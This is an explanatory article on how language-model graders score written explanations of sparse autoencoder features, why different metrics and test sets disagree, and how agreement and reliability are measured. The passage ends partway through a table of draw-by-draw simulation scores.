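# Disagreement between automated graders of learned features, and the reliability of interpretability benchmarks

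## What does an automated grader of learned features do?

In interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, an automated grader is a language model that tests a written explanation of one small part of another model. The grader is given the explanation and some pieces of text, and it predicts which of the texts activate that part. A program then compares the predictions with the recorded activity and scores how closely they match. Researchers use these scores to find out which parts of a model they can describe in words, and to compare methods of dividing a model into parts.

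### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each neuron contributes one number to the list, but single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations (a particular combination of many neurons) and letting the directions overlap.

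A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It learns to copy a model's activations while passing them through a middle layer that is wider than its input but almost entirely zero at any moment. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token and $\hat{x}$ is the copy. The middle layer $h$ has many more entries than $x$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

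$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, penalises large values in $h$ and so pushes most of its entries to zero. The copy is therefore a constant plus a sum of a few directions, the columns of $W_D$, each multiplied by its entry in $h$. A feature is one of these learned directions together with its activation on each token. Some papers call this a "latent" instead. A trained SAE's full set of features is its dictionary.

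Each feature comes out of this training with an index number and a record of where it fires, but no label, so someone has to find out what, if anything, it stands for.

A language model can have thousands or millions of learned features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Larger models need far larger dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9b with about 131,000 features at each of 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in total. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 46 years to label them.

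### Where explain-then-score came from

Scale was a problem before SAEs, because models have many neurons too. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model both to write explanations and to check them. OpenAI reported GPT-4 explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

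Four months later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to SAE features and used the scores to argue that these features are more interpretable than the directions found by older methods such as principal component analysis. So from its first use on SAEs, the score was used to compare methods as well as to check single explanations.

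The original test was expensive. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published cheaper tests with open-source code, and Paulo and colleagues developed these tests into the set that most later work draws on.

### From activations to a score

A pipeline is everything that produces a score, from the corpus to the final formula. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is a good example because other studies have copied much of it.

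The researchers first ran the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, which consists largely of web pages, and recorded the activations of every feature. The choice of corpus affects which features can be scored, because a feature that never activates cannot get an explanation. In the SAEs with 131,000 features, about 30% of the features activated no more than 200 times in that sample, and 15% never did. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the training data of those SAEs, the figures fell to 15% and 1%.

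Next the pipeline selects examples for the explainer, the language model that will write the explanation. Paulo and colleagues show it 40 texts of 32 tokens each. These can be the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, a random sample of all texts on which it fires, or a fixed number from each tenth (decile) of its activations, ranked by strength. The choice affects the explanation. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to one that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, from the television series. When the selection involves chance, selecting again for the same feature can lead to a different explanation.

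The explainer, which in this pipeline is Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, then writes a short description of what the texts have in common. Its prompt puts the active tokens between double angle brackets and lists their strengths after each text. A worked example in the prompt marks "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the explanation that these are common idioms conveying positive sentiment.

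The next step is to assemble the items, the pieces of text that the grader will judge. The correct answers come from the recorded activations, not from human labels. In the simplest test, a text counts as activating if the feature fired anywhere in it. The number and kind of items vary widely between studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how stable these scores are, uses 20 items per feature. Other studies use anything from 14 to 200, even for what is nominally the same test, detection, in which the grader picks out the activating texts.

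| Study | Activating texts | Non-activating texts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 50, five from each decile | 20 random | Llama-3 70b |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, ten from each decile | 100 random | Llama 3.1 70b |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4: the two strongest, and two sampled in proportion to activation | 10 random | GPT-4o mini |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | the 10 strongest | 10 random | Gemini Flash |

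These tests differ in difficulty. An explanation that fits only a feature's strongest activations is unlikely to lose points on a set built from those activations, but should lose points on a set that samples every decile equally.

The grader receives a prompt, the explanation and the texts (five at a time in the setup of Paulo and colleagues) and returns a list of ones and zeros. The wording of the prompt is another choice, and it doesn't always fit the test. In their detection prompt, Paulo and colleagues ask the model which texts possess the feature, but then tell it to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection labels no tokens. The phrase fits fuzzing, a related test that does label tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues reuse the sentence unchanged.

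Last, a metric turns the grader's answers into one number for the feature.

### The metrics

Simulation is the original metric. The grader predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

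A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and worthless predictions would score 0 on average. Cunningham and colleagues simulated each feature on five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The explanation "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. They included strongly activating fragments because a rare feature would hardly fire in such a small random sample. This makes high scores easier to get, because large activations are fairly easy to tell from small ones, and scores on random fragments alone were significantly lower. They used GPT-3.5 as the grader because the method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which OpenAI's public interface supplied for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

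The same name can refer to different tests. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a token-level prediction, but the prompt they print asks for one number per text.

The metrics that need less compute instead treat an explanation as a classifier. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should separate the texts on which the feature fires from the rest. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad, because it covers every activating text but also many others (high recall, low precision). One that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow, because it misses the cases with "won't".

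In detection, the grader decides for each whole text whether the feature fires somewhere in it. It need not say where. A common score is balanced accuracy,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items recognised}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{non-activating items rejected}}{\text{all non-activating items}}\right)$$

which corrects for groups of unequal size. With EleutherAI's 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts, a grader that answered yes every time would be right on 71% of the items, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the level of chance. Other studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5, and if the grader answers only 0 or 1, the two measures coincide.

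Fuzzing applies the same yes-or-no question to tokens. The grader sees each text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marking fits the explanation. In its version, EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each decile, then marked the active tokens in five of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. One example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt uses an explanation about words for American football positions. Marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches is wrong. The score is balanced accuracy or AUC, as for detection. An explanation that names the right tokens but describes their context badly can pass fuzzing and fail detection, which is one reason to run both.

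Detection and fuzzing need only short answers from the grader, so they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 70b as the grader, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. That form needs access to token probabilities. Without that access, simulation has to go token by token, which would cost $18,700.

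Embedding scoring ranks items by their similarity to the explanation, without asking a grader for a verdict. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The explanation becomes a search query, with an instruction to retrieve sentences that could be related to it. The pipeline ranks the items by their cosine similarity to the query, and the score is the AUC of that ranking. The embedding model that Paulo and colleagues used has 400 million parameters, far fewer than a 70-billion-parameter grader, and lowers the cost to about $50 per 100,000 features. They also propose intervention scoring, which tests whether an explanation fits what happens to the model's output when researchers manipulate the feature. The metrics above test only whether an explanation predicts where the feature fires.

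Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework with three further metrics, and it reverses the roles. The grader rates natural texts for how clearly they express the concept in the explanation: 0 for not at all, 1 for partially, 2 for clearly. The pipeline throws out the ones as ambiguous. What remains is a set of texts with and without the concept, and the feature's own activation strength ranks them. The score is the average precision of that ranking,

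$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where $j$ runs down the ranking, $p_j$ is the share of texts above the cut that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. Purity near 1 means that the concept texts sit at the top, with nothing unrelated among them. There is no fixed level of chance here, since a random ranking would score roughly the share of concept texts in the set. And the grader now supplies the answer key. In detection a grader's mistake is a wrong answer to a question with a recorded solution, whereas in purity it changes the solution.

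Intruder detection scores a feature without using an explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, introduced it for SAE features because a low score in the usual pipeline can mean either that the feature makes no sense or that the explainer described it badly. The grader receives five numbered texts and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the texts activate the feature, all from the same decile of activation strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. The prompt highlights the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder, so that missing highlights don't reveal it. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over deciles, and random guessing would score 20%. Paulo and Belrose pair the test with a looser definition of interpretability, under which a person must understand a feature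 well enough to tell where it fires, even if no short phrase describes it.

### From features to dictionaries

A score for one feature helps someone who wants to use that feature. Benchmarks average the scores of many features to judge a whole dictionary. SAEBench does this with a detection-style test on 1,000 features per SAE, as one of its eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues built the suite, used it to compare more than 200 SAEs, and required every metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random choices largely achieves this, to the extent that the grader repeats its own answers, but it doesn't show what score a different random sample, grader or prompt would have given.

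That question concerns reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same features agree. Validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case whether the feature is understandable and the explanation is right. Van der Ben and colleagues study only reliability, which they treat as a precondition for validity because a score that changes with every draw provides little information about the feature. Even a perfectly repeatable score may still be measuring the wrong thing.

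## How can one explanation earn both a high and a low score?

Two pipelines can score the same explanation very differently without either grader making a mistake. The pipelines give their graders different texts and require different judgments about them, so an explanation can be good enough for one test but not the other.

### A constructed example

One of EleutherAI's features fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The following example uses this feature, but its texts and scores are invented. The explanation is "the word stop", and the grader follows it literally. Every text has ten tokens, and the feature fires with the same strength each time.

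Take ten activating texts, each with one "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and ten random texts that don't contain "stop" at all. In detection, the grader accepts all the activating texts and rejects all the random ones, so the balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{10} + \frac{10}{10}\right) = 1.00$$

Now replace the random texts with ten near misses. These contain one "stop" each, but in places where the feature stays inactive, such as "the bus stop". The grader accepts the near misses too, because they contain the word:

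$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{10} + \frac{0}{10}\right) = 0.50$$

The score has dropped from perfect to chance, with the same feature, explanation and grader.

Simulation on the near-miss set gives a third number. There are 200 tokens. The feature fires on 10 of them (a share of 0.05), and the grader predicts activity on all 20 occurrences of "stop" (0.10), which include those 10. Writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the Pearson correlation is

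$$r = \frac{0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.10}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}\,\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}} = \frac{0.045}{0.0654} \approx 0.69$$

In fuzzing, the activating texts have "stop" marked, and the grader accepts all ten. Each near miss has one randomly chosen token marked, and that token is "stop" one time in ten. On average the grader therefore rejects nine of the ten near misses:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{10} + \frac{9}{10}\right) = 0.95$$

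This is an average over possible markings. In about 35% of runs no mark would land on "stop", and the score would be 1.00.

The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow. Suppose half of the activating texts use "don't" and half use "won't". A literal grader recognises five of the ten activating texts and rejects everything else, so its detection score is ½(0.5 + 1) = 0.75 with either kind of negative. Its fuzzing score is also 0.75. In simulation, the grader predicts activity on 5 tokens, all correctly, and the correlation is 0.02375/0.0340, or about 0.70.

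| Test | "the word stop" (too broad) | "stop after don't" (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, random texts | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detection, near misses | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, near misses | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Fuzzing, near misses | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The choice of test can determine which of two flawed explanations scores higher. EleutherAI argues that simulation is biased toward recall, because a grader could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. In this example, the bias comes from the texts rather than the correlation formula, which penalises an explanation that covers twice what it should about as heavily as one that covers half. With random texts in place of the near misses, the broad explanation would score 1.00 in simulation and the narrow one would stay at 0.70.

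### Random or similar negatives

Most pipelines use random negatives, which are easy to collect. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random set of inactive texts is very diverse and unlikely to contain any particular word. Such a set can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in one context.

The choice of inactive examples can change the score a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores the same explanations against two kinds of text on which the feature is inactive. The first kind is random, and the second is text on which a feature with a similar direction fires. For 100 randomly chosen features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9b, switching from the first kind to the second lowered the mean AUC in a detection test from 0.833 to 0.675, which is nearly half of the margin above chance (0.5). The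 experiment covered standard SAEs for eight language models, and each of two models served as explainer while the other graded. In all 16 combinations, the randomly chosen features lost between 0.04 and 0.16. The second kind of text isn't always harder, though. For the 100 features that mattered most to the output of Qwen 2.5 7B, the score rose from 0.586 to 0.625 in one of the two gradings.

Near misses are hard to choose fairly because similar features often fire on the same texts. A text taken from a neighbouring feature without checking may also activate the original feature, and would then be wrongly labelled as a negative. EleutherAI tried negatives from neighbouring features but left the results out of its main findings because it hadn't fully dealt with this overlap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by using only texts that don't activate the original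 feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead choose negatives by how closely they resemble the activating sentences. They report that explanations tend to be too broad, and that close negatives are better at proving them wrong.

A broad explanation may also fit many features at once. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of "plural nouns", which 101 features shared in one set of annotations. The explanation might score well for each feature against random texts, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the features apart. The paper proposes discrimination scoring as an additional test. For each feature, it finds the features whose activations overlap most and samples pairs of texts, one from the original feature and one from an overlapping feature. The score is the share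 of pairs in which the grader rates the original feature's text as the better fit, so a tie counts as a failure. If another feature fired on "bus stop", a literal grader would rate both texts equally for "the word stop", and the explanation would score 0.

Another way to expose a broad explanation is to have a language model write new texts from it and check whether the feature fires. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of explanations failed to produce sentences that activated their feature, although a weak writing model could be part of the reason. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes a new way of training explainers, describes two such features:

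- Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their explanations and scores, described feature 1943 as web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation didn't activate it at all. The feature responds to the Dart programming language, including objects such as "package:flutter" and "Zone".
- A baseline explanation described feature 31936 as third-person singular verbs, when the trigger is the word "Hates" in film titles.

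These two mistakes would probably score differently in detection, because random negatives expose an overly broad explanation when what it describes is common. Third-person verbs are common, so a literal grader would accept many random texts and the score should be poor. Web development instructions are rare in ordinary text, so random negatives would seldom reveal the problem.

Grading an explanation by having a model write new texts from it has the opposite bias and favors narrow explanations. Given the explanation "stop after don't", a model would write only texts that activate the feature. The explanation would get full marks even though it misses every case where the feature activates on "stop" after "won't".

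Scores can disagree even when the explanation isn't at fault. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a feature's sensitivity without using an explanation. They give GPT-4.1 mini a set of 15 texts that activate the feature, ask for ten similar ones, and define sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. Across 2,061 features of an SAE with about a million features, the correlation between sensitivity and the detection-style score from SAEBench was only 0.24. Among the 1,347 features with a SAEBench score of at least 0.9, sensitivity was 0.5 or less for 82 features and 0.2 or less for 23.

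Poor imitations don't seem to explain this, because human raters judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real activating texts, compared with 83% of other real activating texts. So some features fire on only part of what looks like a coherent concept. An explanation that names the whole concept is then too broad, but random negatives contain few texts that fit the concept without activating the feature, which are the cases that would reveal the problem. About 6% of high-scoring features is a small share, but the sample excludes rare features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the texts, so the share in the full dictionary could be different.

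### Strongest or stratified activations

The choice of activating texts matters most for narrow explanations. Suppose the "stop" feature fires more strongly after "don't" than after "won't". The ten strongest texts might then all contain "don't", and "stop after don't" would score 1.00 in detection. The same explanation would score 0.75 if the activating texts were sampled from the whole range and half of them contained "won't".

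On Paulo and colleagues' stratified test sets, neither way of choosing examples for the explainer was always better. For the feature on buffers and Buffy, the explanation based on the strongest examples scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, while the one based on the whole range scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both metrics. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, barely above chance.

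Averaged over several hundred features, examples from the whole range had a small advantage, but not on every metric:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

These are medians, and the differences are small compared with the spread between features. Still, someone who used only embedding scores would choose the strongest examples over examples sampled across quantiles, while someone who used fuzzing would do the opposite. In detection, explanations based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the weakly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues note that a test set of only the strongest activations would have hidden the advantage of sampling widely.

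One reason to test on strong activations anyway is that, as EleutherAI observes, weak activations tend to be less related to the concept the feature seems to stand for, especially in coarser dictionaries. An SAE is an imperfect approximation, and some of its weak activations may be errors that no sensible explanation should cover. A test on the strongest texts therefore measures how well an explanation describes the feature at its clearest, while a stratified test measures how well it describes the feature across all activation strengths. A lower stratified score can thus result from a messy feature as well as from a bad explanation.

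### Whole texts, single tokens and marks

In detection the grader has to find a token that fits the explanation, whereas in fuzzing the tokens are already marked and the grader only has to judge whether they fit.

The difficulty of fuzzing depends on where the wrong marks go. In the constructed example, they were on near misses, and one in ten was on a misleading "stop". EleutherAI instead put its wrong marks on inactive tokens of activating texts. In the example, the only "stop" in an activating text is the active one, so with EleutherAI's method no "stop" would be wrongly marked, and the explanation "the word stop" would score 1.00 despite being too broad.

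The prompt also affects the score when a text has several marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues tell the grader that an example is correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. Another of their worked examples on football positions marks "defensive" (from "defensive end") and "to the". The right answer is 0, because "to the" doesn't fit.

This rule can change a score substantially. Suppose the "stop" feature also fires on the next token, so each activating text has two correct marks, and each near miss has two random marks. Under the every-token rule, a literal grader rejects all the activating texts because one of the marked tokens isn't "stop". It rejects all the near misses for the same reason, so the score is ½(0 + 1) = 0.50. If one fitting token were enough, the grader would accept every activating text and wrongly accept two near misses in ten, for a score of ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.90.

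Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks behind fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia. In activating texts, the site's code marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation, which would remove a weak second mark like the one above. In non-activating texts, the number of marks is the average number of active tokens per activating text, including weakly active ones, rounded up. Over 1,001 runs on features of GPT-2 small, non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9. Under an every-token rule, each extra mark is another chance to find a token that doesn't fit, so the non-activating texts become easier to reject.

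The worked examples in a prompt can also set different standards for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues use the football explanation in both their detection and fuzzing prompts, adding that it concerns "specifically the tight end position". In the detection prompt, the sample answer is 0 for a text about a defensive end but 1 for a text about a tackle and a guard. In the fuzzing prompt, a text with "running backs" and the "end" of "Defensive end" marked gets a 1. A grader that follows these examples could reasonably apply the explanation more strictly in detection than in fuzzing.

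### How closely the metrics agree

Paulo and colleagues measured how closely five metrics agree on 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9b.

One of the five, surprisal scoring, tests whether an explanation makes a text more predictable. A language model computes the probability of text $x$ after reading the explanation $z$, and again after reading a fixed dummy explanation $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference

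$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

should be larger for activating texts than for others, and the score is the AUC of a ranking by this difference.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how two metrics rank the explanations. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
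| Simulation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1 |

In this order, each metric agrees best with its neighbours, and agreement falls steadily with distance. The order runs from metrics that depend on single tokens to metrics that depend on whole texts. Simulation requires identifying the exact tokens, and fuzzing tests tokens that are already marked. Detection requires a fitting token somewhere in the text, while embedding and surprisal scores depend mostly on the text as a whole. One would expect this pattern if the metrics measured different things, but not if they were five noisy measurements of a single quality.

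Surprisal has the lowest single correlation in Paulo and colleagues' table, 0.15 with simulation, but its average correlation with the other four metrics is 0.47, while simulation's is 0.41. The table therefore only partly supports their description of surprisal as the metric that correlates least with the others. Surprisal agrees well with embedding and detection and poorly with the two token-level metrics, probably because it adds up changes in probability over all the tokens of a text. An explanation that gives the right topic makes many words more predictable, whether or not it identifies the token on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues also think their surprisal setup could be improved, since it relies on the model adjusting its predictions to a short description. Some of the disagreement may therefore be measurement error.

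Grader mistakes probably cause some of the other gaps too. On a subset of 100 features, the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38, which is still low, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the simulation instead of Llama.

The correlations also depend on how the pipeline generated the explanations. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, fuzzing and detection scores showed no correlation for explanations based on random samples, compared with a correlation of 0.73 in the table. EleutherAI also reported that its grader was very poor at spotting wrongly marked texts, so its fuzzing scores may have contained little information.

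Graders can still disagree when scores are averaged over features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two SAE designs on Pythia-160M and found a difference of 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores but only 0.01 in fuzzing scores.

### Reading a split score

A split score can be more informative than either number alone. Paulo and colleagues describe four features from the Gemma SAEs on which two metrics disagree sharply:

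| Feature | What the explanation describes | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 2 | Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing 0.90 | Detection 0.43 |
| Layer 8, no. 281 | URLs with query parameters | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 |
| Layer 24, no. 8 | Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 |
| Layer 16, no. 10 | Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 |

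High fuzzing with low detection suggests that the explanation identifies the right kind of token but not the context in which the feature fires. The linking-verb feature fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". When "is" was marked, the grader accepted it as a linking verb. Without marks, the grader rejected texts like this one and accepted others where the feature was inactive, including a sentence in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". Linking verbs are so common that the explanation barely narrows down which texts activate the feature. This makes it unreliable for anyone who wants to use the feature to find texts, despite its fuzzing score of 0.90.

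A high fuzzing score with a low simulation score means that the grader can use the explanation to confirm where a feature activates, but not to predict it. For the URL feature, fuzzing only required telling marked links from marked non-links. Simulation required predicting which parts of a URL activate the feature, and the explanation doesn't specify them. The gap between the scores is smaller than it looks because chance is 0.5 in fuzzing and 0 in simulation. The median simulation score with the same grader was only 0.29 in a sample of 100 features, so a score of 0.19 is below the median, but not drastically.

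The conjunction feature's low score reflects the metric more than the explanation. In simulation, the grader correctly predicted that the feature would activate on "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs". But an embedding model compares content, and a sentence about construction costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions. A low embedding score is therefore weak evidence against an explanation of a grammatical feature.

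The movement feature shows the opposite pattern. Most of its activating texts do mention movement, and the embedding model detected this. In simulation, the grader predicted activity on the wrong words, such as "waited", and missed the real activation in "to close down". The explanation helps somewhat with finding activating texts, but it barely helps identify what in them activates the feature.

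A low fuzzing score with a high detection score would also suggest that the explanation identifies the right context but the wrong token. A high detection score against random texts with a low one against similar texts suggests that the explanation is too broad or that the feature fires on only part of a concept. To tell which, a researcher has to look at the near misses and ask whether a more specific explanation would exclude them.

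These diagnoses only work if the gap between the scores is real. With the 200 texts per feature that Paulo and colleagues used, the gap between 0.90 and 0.43 is far too large to be due to chance. But many pipelines use 20 texts or fewer, and then a few texts can produce a gap of 0.1 or 0.2.

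## How is agreement measured, and how much disagreement is only chance?

Two graders can disagree because one scores all the features lower by about the same amount, or because they rank the features differently. A constant offset matters little to someone who uses a single grader to find the best-explained features, but it can invalidate a comparison between papers that used different graders. A difference in ranking can leave the averages unchanged and still replace most of the features at the top of the list. Chance adds to both kinds of disagreement, because each score comes from a small sample of texts.

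### Offsets and rankings

Suppose that three graders score the same five features. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

B ranks the features exactly as A does but is 0.20 harsher. C has the same average as A but a different order. The usual measures give very different pictures of these two disagreements:

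| Measure | A and B (offset) | A and C (different order) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One-way ICC | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The mean difference reflects only the offset, and the two correlations reflect only the change of order. Pearson correlation also ignores stretching. If a grader squeezed A's scores into half the range, from 0.80 down to 0.60, its scores would still correlate perfectly with A's, but the consistency ICC would fall to 0.80. Readers therefore can't tell from a correlation alone whether graders' scores are interchangeable, or from averages alone whether the graders score the same features highly.

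### Agreement on single texts

In detection and fuzzing, researchers can also compare the graders' yes-or-no verdicts text by text. The raw share of matching verdicts can be misleading, because two graders who both say no most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each grader kept its overall rate of yes answers but distributed them at random.

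Suppose two graders each say yes to 10 of 100 texts, with only 3 in common. They agree on 86% of the texts, but chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.22. If each had said yes to half of the texts, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

Kappa doesn't distinguish a difference in strictness from other kinds of disagreement. If one grader accepts 50 of 100 texts and a stricter one accepts 30 of those 50, they agree on 80 texts and kappa is 0.60, even though the stricter grader accepts nothing that the other rejects.

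### Three forms of the intraclass correlation

The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It has several forms, which differ in how they treat an offset. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

For feature $i$ in measurement $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average and $r_i$ is the feature's lasting distance from it. The offset $c_j$ affects every feature in that measurement, as a harsh grader would. The rest, $v_{ij}$, is noise. If these parts have variances $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$, the two-way forms are

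$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

The consistency form ignores the offset, so it also estimates how reliable the scores would be if researchers could correct for harshness. The agreement form counts the offset as error.

The one-way form assumes that there is no offset. It suits a design in which the measurements of different features have nothing in common, for example when every feature gets its own independent samples of text. With $k$ scores per feature, its estimate is

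$$\text{ICC}_{\text{one-way}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and $MS_W$ is the typical variance among the $k$ scores of one feature. Papers often label the one-way, agreement and consistency forms ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1).

This estimate is negative whenever $MS_W$ is larger than $MS_B$, even though the share of variance it estimates can't be. This can happen by chance if the true value is close to zero, especially with few features. An offset between the graders can also cause it. If grader B in the example were 0.40 harsher than A instead of 0.20, the two would still rank all five features identically, but the one-way estimate would be (0.05 − 0.08)/(0.05 + 0.08) = −0.23.

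Liljequist and colleagues therefore recommend computing all three forms. If the three values are nearly equal, there is no important offset. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there is an important offset and the one-way form is misleading.

This affects how to read the main study of draws. A draw is one random selection of example texts, in this case 10 of a feature's 100 most strongly activating texts. Van der Ben and colleagues made five draws per feature and used the one-way form for them, and the agreement form for changes of corpus, explainer and wording. But the average simulation score shifted a lot between draws:

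| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

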